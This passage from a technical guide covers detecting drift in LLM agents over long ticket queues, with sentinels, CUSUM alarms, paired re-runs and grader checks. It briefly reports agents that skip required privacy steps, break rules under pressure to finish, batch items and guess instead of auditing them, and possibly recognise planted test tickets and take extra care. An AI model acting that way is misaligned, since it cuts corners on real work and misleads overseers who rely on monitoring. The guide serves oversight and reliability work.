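Drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over from a drifting agent, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. This is mildly reassuring, because sorting a queue of patients offers fewer choices than running a fund and is closer to sorting tickets.

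The results are more worrying for operators when the system prompt itself changes. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the prompt to set the emissions goal, without announcing the change in a new message. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. If an operator corrects a category definition in the prompt at ticket 5,000 and keeps the session open, some agents may keep using the old definition.

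### One rule for fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, come closer to testing neutral work. They built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, with a new everyday question in each turn. They gave 11 models rules such as "Don't use any pronouns", and nobody argued against the rules. They scored each turn separately, so one failure did not count against later turns.

When the models had a single rule from the first message, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules given at the start and by 63% when the rules arrived one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with one rule.

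The later questions don't seem to have been harder. When a new rule replaced the old one every ten turns, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41, then fell again, often faster than before. So the models could still follow a recently stated rule late in a conversation, and a long context alone doesn't explain the decline. However, when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the harness dropped the oldest text, which could have included the rule. A ticket harness should always keep its instructions in the context to prevent this.

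Coding agents show a similar decline over fewer but longer turns. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on building software over 5 to 10 turns while following an average of 91 rules. The share of rules followed fell from 82% in the first two turns to 76% in turns 9 and 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 82% to 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The projects and the number of rules grew along the way, and only the longer projects had a ninth turn, so these figures don't separate the effect of more turns from that of rising difficulty.

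Agents kept following rules in a project's policy file more reliably than rules in user messages. But the two places contained different rules, so this doesn't prove that moving a rule to the policy file would help. Agents also followed changes to existing rules less well than new rules. But in the fifty-turn conversations, replacing a rule restored accuracy, perhaps because the replacement was usually unrelated to the old rule. Changing a limit from 50 words to 30, by contrast, leaves the old number in the context, where it can interfere with the new one.

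### A comment in every function

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports the test most like a batch job, with one trivial rule and many similar outputs. McMillan told coding agents to begin every function they wrote with the comment "@tracked", and a program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. The rule was easy to understand, and no agent wrote the comment without being told to.

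In the main group of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the odds that the agent included the comment fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that began with an 80% chance of complying would have a 64% chance by the fifteenth function.

The actual decline was uneven and varied by task. Compliance showed no overall downward trend when agents added a login system. When they built an analytics page, compliance in one kind of file fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in the next twelve and 14% after that, while compliance in other kinds of file stayed high. The agents chose the order of the functions, so the later ones may have differed in ways that made the rule easier to overlook. McMillan also noticed the trend during the analysis and had not planned to test for it. Sessions had at most about 25 functions, so it would be a mistake to extend the trend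 to thousands of tickets.

The rule's position in the instruction file made no detectable difference, and neither did lengthening the file from 25 lines to 500. This is further evidence that the share of the context taken up by instructions doesn't explain much by itself.

Serval's ledger ran for 400 steps, longer than any of these tests, and the simple processing of each line showed no clear decline. A rule that the agent applies in every reply may therefore last for hundreds of steps, at least when the output is one short line in a fixed format. The result could differ for a rule about tone, or for one that applies to a single ticket in 500, but none of these studies tests such a rule for that long.

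### Rules that fail for other reasons

An agent can break a rule late in a session because the work has changed. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a chat agent kept to its length limit in 82% of early replies and 62% of those after the fifteenth turn. But the agent departed from its rules most when it had the most to do, so the later replies may have needed to cover more.

Agents break other rules from the start. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), agents skipped the required step of hiding personal information in 96% of sessions on one task, but 97% complied on another task that asked them to record their reasons. If an operator discovers at ticket 3,000 that the agent isn't looking up orders, it is worth checking whether the agent ever did.

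Pressure to finish can lead agents to break rules even without a long history. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested a harness that told agents to complete the job and prompted them again whenever they stopped. In 439 pairs of runs, the agent broke a rule only in the run with this pressure, and in half of those pairs it did so before the first repeat prompt. When the harness sent only a neutral marker, the number of violations did not differ significantly from normal in 23 of 24 comparisons. A harness that feeds an agent tickets can likewise send the next ticket without urging the agent to clear the queue.

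## How can drift be detected while a run is in progress?

An operator can detect drift during a run by adding sentinels (tickets with known answers) and by repeating some ordinary tickets in fresh calls and comparing the results. With both methods, the operator has to distinguish drift from the variation any model shows, so it makes sense to measure that variation before the run starts. Signals that are easier to collect, such as reply length, can be measured on every ticket but rarely show whether the answers have got worse.

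### How much results vary without drift

The *noise floor* is how much results differ when nothing has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured it for coding agents by running the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve setups. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model give the same output every time, didn't help. At that setting, one agent built on Qwen3-32B solved from 19.8% to 25.2% of the tasks. Tiny rounding differences in the server's arithmetic can change a token, and one changed token early on can lead an agent to try a different solution.

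Single answers vary less than whole agent runs. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered the same 25,282 questions twice, and 1.3% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software, which in theory should also make no difference, flipped between 2.4% and 2.8%. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested web-development agents at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between two equivalent runs. The rate for a ticket agent that only picks a label is probably closer to 1.3%, while the rate for one that searches a database and writes a reply may be closer to 11.5%.

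To measure the noise floor for a particular job, an operator can run a few hundred tickets twice in fresh calls. If a share *f* of the answers flip among *N* tickets, chance alone gives the difference in accuracy between the two runs a standard deviation of about

√(*f*/*N*).

If 5% of 400 tickets flip, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so a two-point gap between a session and a set of fresh calls would be unremarkable.

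### Choosing and placing sentinels

The simplest way to place sentinels is to give each position in the queue the same small chance, such as 1 in 50, of receiving one. Fixed intervals are riskier because a run can have weak points at regular positions, like the skipped rounds in Pai and Xian's digest task, and evenly spaced sentinels could miss them all.

Very easy sentinels are of little use. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness, and its result never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions cut the test by about half but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that appeared when they compressed the model. A good set of sentinels therefore includes many borderline tickets, such as one that mentions both a refund and a login problem. The agent will make more errors on these than on ordinary tickets, so they can show that accuracy has changed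 but can't be used to estimate accuracy across the queue. Rare rules, such as passing legal threats to a manager, need their own sentinels.

Each sentinel should appear only once in a session, or the agent can copy its earlier answer from the context. The harness must also stop the agent from sending a real refund to a customer whose case closed last year. Scoring the category, urgency level and reply separately helps, since Serval's ledger showed that an error in one part of an answer can hide an error in another.

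A sentinel may fail to reveal drift if the agent recognises it and takes more care. The agent could recognise a copy of an old ticket by its old date, an out-of-sequence ticket number, or an order that the database lists as closed. Some agents in Imas and colleagues' experiment recognised that it was a study, but it appears that no one has tested whether working agents notice planted tickets. An operator can ask a separate model to find the one sentinel in a batch of 50. If the model succeeds much more often than the 2% expected by chance, the sentinels are too easy to spot. The operator can also check whether the agent writes more or makes more tool calls on sentinels than on the tickets around them.

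### Turning errors into an alarm

A few errors on sentinels don't prove drift, so the operator needs a rule for when to act. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this to change-point detection, the statistical problem of detecting a shift quickly without too many false alarms. A standard tool for this is the *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) *chart*, which keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls with each correct answer.

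Suppose a healthy agent gets 2% of sentinels wrong and the operator wants to know if this rises to 5%. An error is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 times as likely at the higher rate, and a correct answer is 0.95/0.98 = 0.969 times as likely. The chart uses the natural logarithms of these ratios:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *w*ₙ),

where *w*ₙ is +0.916 after an error and −0.031 after a correct answer. The score never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 3. It takes about 30 correct answers to cancel one error, while four errors within 25 sentinels are enough to raise the alarm.

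At an error rate of 5%, the score rises by an average of 0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0163 per sentinel, so it takes roughly 184 sentinels to reach 3. That is 9,200 tickets if one in 50 is a sentinel, or 1,840 if one in 10 is. (The floor at zero shortens the average wait to about 150 sentinels.) During those 9,200 tickets, the agent would make about 276 more errors than a healthy one. A run of 10,000 tickets with sentinels at 1 in 50 could easily finish before the alarm sounds. Larger changes are much easier to catch, and the same estimate gives 19 sentinels if the error rate jumps to 20%.

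The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. With a healthy agent and a threshold of 3, chance clusters of errors would set off the alarm about once in 2,000 sentinels on average. The chance of a false alarm during a run is then a little under 10% with 200 sentinels but about 40% with 1,000. A threshold of 5 reduces the chance for 1,000 sentinels to about 6%, but by the simple estimate it also increases the delay from 184 sentinels to 307.

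The 2% baseline should come from fresh calls, because the first few hundred tickets of the session would already include any early change, such as the fall in effort that Froger and colleagues saw from the second task onwards.

A seemingly simpler rule, testing the latest results for a significant change each time a new one arrives, is prone to false alarms. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, but the chance of getting at least one grows over hundreds of tests. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried this rule at a 5% significance level on streams of scores in which nothing had changed, and got a false alarm in 75% of them.

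Li's alternative works like a series of bets that something has changed. The bets start with 1 unit of money and have no expected profit if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks. The CUSUM weights can make the same kind of bet by multiplying the money by 2.5 after an error and by 0.969 after a correct answer. The chart's threshold of 3 is almost exactly the logarithm of 20, so removing the floor limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5% for the whole run, provided the healthy error rate really is 2%. However, without the floor, the score keeps falling while the agent is healthy. It would be at about −6 after 500 healthy sentinels, and would then take far longer to reach 3 if the agent got worse. For a long run in which drift might start late, the ordinary chart with a higher threshold seems the better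 choice.

### Repeating ordinary tickets in fresh calls

Paired re-runs compare the session with fresh calls directly. The harness picks 400 tickets that the agent has already handled in the session and sends each one again in a fresh call. The agent can't take special care with these tickets, because nobody has chosen them yet when it handles them. The results might be:

| | Right in fresh call | Wrong in fresh call |
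|---|---|---|
| **Right in session** | 342 | 6 |
| **Wrong in session** | 18 | 34 |

The agent was right on 87% of the tickets in the session and 90% in fresh calls, a gap of 3 points. To see whether chance could explain it, Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of *McNemar's test*, which uses only the tickets with different results. There are 24 of these. If the session made no difference, each would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is

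*p* = 2 × Σ C(24, *k*) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023, summing over *k* from 0 to 6.

This is fairly good evidence of drift, though the size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 5.4 points. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test that counts only changes for the worse, which would halve the *p*-value. A two-sided test suits a ticket run better because a session can also improve the agent's performance.

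Pairing removes the effect of item difficulty because each ticket is run both in the session and in a fresh call. The 34 tickets that were wrong both times may be hard, and the 342 that were right both times may be easy, but neither group affects the comparison. If the operator had compared 400 session tickets with 400 different tickets in fresh calls, the same accuracies of 87% and 90% would give a *p*-value of about 0.18, because one group might have contained harder tickets.

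Detecting a small gap requires many pairs. If 6% of results differ between the two settings, as they do here, about 520 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap, and about 4,700 give the same chance of detecting a one-point gap. Even when nobody knows the right labels in advance, a person needs to check only the tickets that the session and the fresh call labelled differently, ideally without knowing which label came from which.

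The comparison is fair only if the fresh call uses the same model, settings and tools at about the same time, and if nothing the ticket depends on has changed. If the agent has already issued a refund, for example, the fresh call will find a different order record. The pairs should also be spread across the run. If 15 of the 18 session errors came from one stretch of 30 tickets, they could all stem from one bad answer that the agent kept imitating, and the coin-toss calculation would overstate the evidence. Spreading the pairs also shows how any drift develops. A gap that is the same at ticket 100 and ticket 5,000 suggests an early change that held steady, while a growing gap suggests that something is accumulating.

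An operator with many completed runs can also estimate how the hazard changes with position in the run. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung did this in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* with 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps, in which an agent could wait for a reward or claim it and end the run. Their regression estimated how the risk of claiming the reward at each step depended on conditions such as whether other agents were watching. The method is good for comparing setups, but an operator can learn little from it about a single run in progress, because each run can have only one first failure.

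### Signals that need no answer key

The harness can record other signals for every ticket at almost no cost:

| Signal | What a change might mean | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per ticket | Less reasoning, or longer replies | Whether the agent skipped useful work or no longer needed it |
| Tool calls per ticket | Missing or repeated lookups | Results that the agent fetches and then ignores |
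| Required checks performed | Refund promises without a database lookup | A lookup with the wrong order number |
| Share of tickets given each label | A growing preference for one category | Mistakes that cancel out, such as equal numbers of billing and refund tickets swapped |
| Near-duplicate replies | A stock reply that no longer depends on the ticket | Copied replies with new names and numbers |
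| Format errors | Invented categories, missing fields or extra text | Wrong answers in the right format |

Output tokens are probably the best early warning, since effort fell much further than accuracy in Froger and colleagues' long sessions. For the same reason, a fall in tokens alone is a good reason to do more paired re-runs, but not enough to justify stopping a run. A change in the mix of tickets can also move most of these signals, so it helps to log the same signals for the fresh calls.

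Counting tool calls can miss a change in their order. An agent that used to look up a customer's order before writing the reply might start writing the reply before looking up the order, with the same number of calls. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) measures changes in tool use and in call order separately. One measure compares the share of calls that go to each tool. The other counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of calls into another. The paper also provides a statistical test of whether sequences differ more between two groups than within them. The paper uses this test to compare agents on original and altered versions of the same tasks, but it could also be used to compare a session with fresh calls.

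*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step from its text, its tool use and the model's uncertainty about each token. The monitor then adds up its prediction errors with a CUSUM. Dubey tested it mostly on failures planted in short agent tasks. Depending on the dataset, it caught 48 to 100% of loops but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. An agent that confidently files tickets under the wrong category behaves much like a healthy one, so this kind of monitor would probably miss it too.

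The monitor also needed recalibration for each model. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and then used it on a Llama model doing the same tasks, it raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs. An operator who changes models must therefore collect healthy runs from the new model before trusting the alarms.

Simple checks by an ordinary program did better than the monitor where the task allowed them. One program recalculated each run's stated total from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call. It caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. A ticket harness could check in the same way that the refund amount in a reply matches the database. Sentinels and paired re-runs are still necessary because an ordinary program can't check whether a vague complaint belongs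 under billing or account access.

### Finding the cause

Once an alarm sounds, running the same sentinels in fresh calls narrows down the cause:

| Sentinels in the session | Same sentinels in fresh calls | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than before | Unchanged | Something specific to the session, such as its accumulated context |
| Worse than before | Worse than before | A changed model, a serving fault, or a change to shared instructions or tools |
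| Unchanged | Unchanged | Harder tickets, if accuracy on ordinary tickets has fallen |

The fresh calls need a result from before the run for comparison, which is another reason to measure the noise floor first.

Serving faults do happen. Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (September 2025) reports that the company had found and fixed the causes of several quality problems. Willison (2025) quotes the dates in *Anthropic status*. One bug affected "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew in the last week. Another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September. If such a bug hit sessions and fresh calls equally, both would get worse, as in the second row of the table.

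But a fault that affects few requests is hard to detect. If it affected 2% of requests and caused errors in half of those, the error rate would rise from 2% to about 3%. At 3%, the CUSUM score described above still falls slightly on average, so the alarm would sound only by chance. To detect a change that small, an operator needs a chart tuned to 3% and many more sentinels.

The harness can also cause problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the surrounding software. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In April, it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and one evaluation later showed that this lowered performance by 3%. These two changes would also worsen fresh calls through the same harness.

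The remaining change looked like context drift. From 26 March, the harness was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Only sessions that had been idle were affected, so sentinels would have got worse in those sessions and stayed the same in fresh calls. The first row of the table therefore shows that the problem is in the session, but doesn't prove that the length or content of the context caused it. Sending the same saved history through an earlier version of the harness would help to distinguish context drift from a harness fault. So would a log of every request's settings, because the faulty harness was instructing the server to discard the reasoning.

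The case also shows why operators shouldn't rely on the provider to notice such faults. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and several weeks of testing found nothing wrong with the 25-word instruction. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. A ticket run is easier to diagnose because the operator can keep the harness and its settings fixed throughout.

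### When the grader changes

If a second model grades the replies for tone, a change in that model can look like drift in the agent. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 school essays and found that moving to a new version of a model changed the average grade in all five cases tested, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. An operator who switched graders at ticket 5,000 could see warmth scores fall suddenly even though the agent's writing had not changed.

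To detect changes in the grader, operators can keep a set of old replies that people have graded and have the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. The agent can't affect those replies, so if their scores change, the grader has changed. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, while detecting the smallest took about 100. Averaging several grades per essay made the scores more consistent but not more accurate.

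Li turns this into a rule for deciding whether the agent or the grader has changed. One alarm tracks the grades of new replies, and another tracks the grades of old ones. If the alarm on the old replies sounds first, or within a set window of items after the other, the rule attributes the change to the grader. When the grader switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rule was right in all 60 simulated runs. When the change was a stricter grading prompt, which made the product look worse, the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs with a window of 300 items. The grader has to rescore old replies often enough for their alarm to keep up. The rule can also miss a real decline in the agent that coincides with a change in the grader, because it attributes the change to the grader whenever both alarms sound close together.

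*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that after a change of grader, an operator can safely correct the new grades by adding a constant only if the whole scale has moved. If the new grader ranks the replies differently, the operator has to grade the earlier ones again, and if its grades no longer separate good replies from bad, they should not be used. For a run that takes a day or two, keeping one grader version throughout is easier.

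### Two published indices

Some researchers have proposed a single number for detecting drift, but neither of the two best-developed proposals is ready to use on a batch of tickets. Rath's *Agent Stability Index* combines twelve measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. Response consistency accounts for 30% of the index, tool use for 25%, coordination between agents for 25%, and a group that includes reply length, new kinds of error and human corrections for 20%. The index is calculated over a window of the latest 50 interactions, and it signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

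With these weights, even severe problems may not set off the alarm. Each group contains three measures, so a single measure counts for at most 10% of the total. If new kinds of error and human corrections both reached their worst values while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.87. None of the twelve measures is simply accuracy on items with known answers, and the three coordination measures don't apply to a single agent. If the window moves forward one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions, so waiting for three adds little protection against false alarms.

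Another weakness is that the baseline comes from the first 20 interactions, which may already include an early fall in effort. Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure, like Rath's others, comes from simulation.

The *Meltdown Onset Point* from *Beyond pass@1* does come from real agents, in 23,392 attempts at tasks. It measures how varied an agent's last five tool calls are, using their entropy:

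*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool *i*. The paper counts a meltdown when *H* is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier. Five calls to the same tool give an entropy of 0, and five calls to five different tools give 2.32. With three different tools, the most it can be is 1.52, so the alarm can sound only if the agent has used at least four different tools in five calls.

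This makes the index a poor fit for its stated purpose. The paper's description of a meltdown includes repeating the same tool call, but such a loop has very low entropy and would never trigger the alarm. The test harness caught these loops with a separate rule, which stopped the agent after three identical calls within six steps. A ticket agent could also trigger a false alarm by working carefully on a difficult ticket after several easy ones, if it read the ticket, looked up the order, checked the refund policy and searched for earlier complaints.

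DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates on the longest tasks, at 19% and 13%, but they also completed the most work on those tasks. The researchers attribute this to stronger models trying more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control. Many of the alarms counted as meltdowns may also have been false. The table for comparing the alarm with human judgements of a meltdown is empty because the researchers left that labelling for later. They suggest using the alarm to trigger a context reset from the last verified checkpoint, but have not tested whether this helps.

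## What does a fresh start for every item achieve, and what does it lose?

Starting each ticket with a fresh call keeps earlier tickets out of the model's context, so even at ticket 9,000 it has no earlier replies to imitate and no old order numbers to confuse with the current one.

In Tag1's *How to deal with AI Agents that Phone It In* (December 2025), the engineer Scott Hadfield describes a batch job that needed a fresh call for each item. A Claude Sonnet agent had to find a website's add-on modules and run a second agent to check each one's security. The first few reports were solid, but later ones seemed to rely on guesses about what a module did. After 18 of the 25 modules, the agent wrote "there's still 6 modules left, I'll batch those into the same audit". Hadfield replaced the first agent with a short script that calls the second agent once per module, so modules can't be batched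 into one audit. He gives no scores, so it's unclear how much the quality fell.

Fresh calls do not prevent drift that comes through other channels, such as shared files and changes of model. They also do not remove any bias that the model has on every item. If the model tends to file delivery refunds under billing, it will do so at about the same rate from the first ticket to the last.

Such a bias can be worse in fresh calls than in batches. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four models screen 790 abstracts for a medical review, with between 1 and 790 abstracts in each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant abstracts when it read them one at a time and 98% when it read 200 at once. Ten repeats of the one-at-a-time test gave almost the same result, so the lower score wasn't due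 to chance. The prompt may be partly responsible, because its rules required models to include any report from a study they had already included, and a model that sees a single abstract can't do that.

### A million steps, one call at a time

The most extreme test of fresh calls is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

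Each call to OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini model made one move. The model received the rules, the solving procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. Unlike tickets, the moves depend on each other, but only the latest move and position passed from one call to the next.

The model got 0.22% of sampled steps wrong. At that rate, a single chain of calls would have an even chance of failing by step 315. MAKER therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It also discarded replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. With these precautions, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

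Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated what it would cost with different models, aiming for a 95% chance of no error. These are some of the projections from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*:

| Model | Errors per step | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 votes | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 votes | $9,400 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6% | 6 votes | $1,700 |
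| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 votes | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 votes | $71,200 |

Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini over the cheapest option, gpt-oss-20b, because its service was more reliable. The error rate per step stayed about the same as they added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, even though each extra disk doubles the length of the job. This is the expected result if isolation prevents earlier steps from affecting later ones through the context.

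### How voting reduces errors

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, all wrong votes are for the same answer, and voting stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead. Any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer and contains *w* wrong votes must contain *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) (1 − *p*)^*w*. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends in a win for the wrong answer and has probability *p*^*w* (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*).

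The first probability divided by the second is *p*^*k* / (1 − *p*)^*k*, whatever *w* is. Every winning sequence has one such mirror image, so the total chances of a right and a wrong result are in the same ratio. One side wins eventually, so the two chances add up to 1, and the chance of a right result is

*P* = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

For *s* steps, the chance of no error at all is *P*^*s*. With 1,048,575 steps and *p* = 0.99, this gives:

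| Lead *k* | Chance of a wrong result per step | Chance of no error in the run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the lead from three to four costs a third more and cuts the error rate by a factor of 99. The required lead therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. At gpt-4.1-mini's measured error rate, a lead of three is enough for a 99% chance of a flawless run.

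A batch of tickets rarely needs to be flawless. If an agent gets 1% of 10,000 tickets wrong, requiring a lead of two votes would in theory cut the number of errors from about 100 to about one, while doubling the number of calls.

### When every vote makes the same mistake

That calculation assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong vote on a ticket doesn't make another more likely, and that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Suppose instead that all the errors come from 111 ambiguous tickets, which the model gets wrong 90% of the time. The overall error rate is still 1%. But on these tickets, voting until one answer leads by two picks the wrong answer 98.8% of the time, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 110.

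Meyerson and colleagues checked whether the same steps fail repeatedly by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps. No step went wrong both times. At the measured error rate, each run would contain only about 22 errors, so the chance that a failed step fails again could still be as high as 13%. In the full run, one step needed 18 votes before the right answer was far enough ahead. Discarding long and badly formatted replies helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

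Voting was much less successful on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two equal rows of pieces have to swap places. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces per side it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Extra votes can't fix those steps, and once a wrong position has passed to the next call, nothing in that fresh call shows that it is wrong.

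Their remedy is to restore a little context. If several fresh calls disagree about a step, the model works out the next eight steps together, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and the system takes a vote on the disputed step. With 12 pieces per side, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 0% of runs with single isolated calls, 16% with voting and 56% with this method. However, a mistake that all the first calls share goes unnoticed, because only disagreement triggers the method. Different models had trouble with different steps, so asking a second model may be a better check than asking the same one again.

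An operator can use disagreement in the same way, by sending a ticket to a person when two fresh calls give it different labels. This won't catch tickets that the model mislabels the same way each time, so the operator still needs sentinels.

MAKER also requires someone to divide the job into steps and supply the procedure first. This is easy for Towers of Hanoi, and for a queue of tickets because the tickets arrive already separated.

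### The cost of rereading

Starting fresh for every ticket means repeating the instructions each time, but it costs far less than running a session, where every call resends the whole history.

Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each ticket takes 500 and each answer takes 300. In a single session, call *i* reads the instructions, *i* tickets and *i* − 1 earlier answers. Over *n* tickets, the input adds up to

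2,000*n* + 500 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + 300 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

An agent that handles 1,000 tickets in one session without a reset reads about 402 million tokens. With a reset every 20 tickets, it reads 202,000 tokens per session, or 10.1 million across the 50 sessions. With a fresh call for every ticket, it reads 2,500 tokens per call, or 2.5 million in total.

*Caching* narrows these differences. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its work on that text and charge less for it. Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 onwards, charge at most a tenth of the normal price for these tokens, according to Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*. The last column below converts cached tokens to their full-price equivalent at that rate, leaving out any charge for storing them:

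| Layout | Input tokens | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 402 million | 40.9 million |
| Reset every 20 tickets | 10.1 million | 1.7 million |
| Fresh call for each ticket | 2.5 million | 0.70 million |
| 25 tickets per prompt | 0.58 million | 0.51 million |

Caching reduces the cost of the session by 90%, but the session still costs 58 times as much as fresh calls. The total costs of the last two rows are closer than the table suggests, because both have the same output cost. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the 300,000 output tokens cost $1.50. With caching, fresh calls cost $2.20 in total and prompts of 25 tickets cost $2.01. Without caching, the totals would be $4.00 and $2.08.

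These figures hold if the agent writes the same amount in each layout. It may write more in fresh calls, as the models in Froger and colleagues' tests did. Even if every answer were twice as long, the fresh calls would cost only $3.70.

To benefit from caching, the harness has to put the instructions before the ticket, because even a ticket number at the top would make every prompt begin differently. Providers also set a minimum length for a cached beginning, from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so 2,000 tokens of instructions may be too short. In that case, adding worked examples can save money. If the minimum is 4,096 tokens, 2,000 tokens of instructions are billed in full every time, while 4,200 tokens of instructions and examples cost only as much as 420 uncached tokens.

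### Several items in one prompt

Putting several tickets into one prompt is a compromise between a session and fresh calls. Average accuracy often drops little. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets in each prompt. For six of the models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within two points of accuracy with one, at less than a fifth of the token cost. The saving was large because tweets are short compared with the instructions.

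Larger prompts were riskier. With 250 or more tweets per prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points, partly because a program could no longer read their output. In Fagerberg and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini found 88% of the relevant abstracts with 200 abstracts per prompt, but 48% with 400. Gemini 2.5 Pro still found 98% with all 790 in one prompt.

Accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change. To measure how many change, Xie and Alanwar tested five open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks of 2,000 items each. The models judged each item alone and in several random batches of 25. In one case, Qwen3-4B marked a student's answer as correct when judging it alone, as partly correct in two batches, and as correct in a third.

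When the models judged how harmful a comment was or graded a short answer, moving an item to a different batch changed 11 to 22% of decisions. Trivial prompt edits, such as rewording the instruction, changed 4 to 8%. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6 to 15%. Deciding whether a review deserved at least four stars was much easier, and only 3 to 4% of decisions changed. For tickets, assigning a clear category is probably more like the star-rating task, and judging urgency is probably more like judging harm.

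Most of the effect came from the order of the other items and the item's own position in the prompt, while an estimated 11 to 22% came from which items shared the prompt. Shuffling each batch nine times and taking a vote, at nine times the cost, still left 52 to 60% of the changes between batches. Even with only five items per prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions differed from those the models made on single items.

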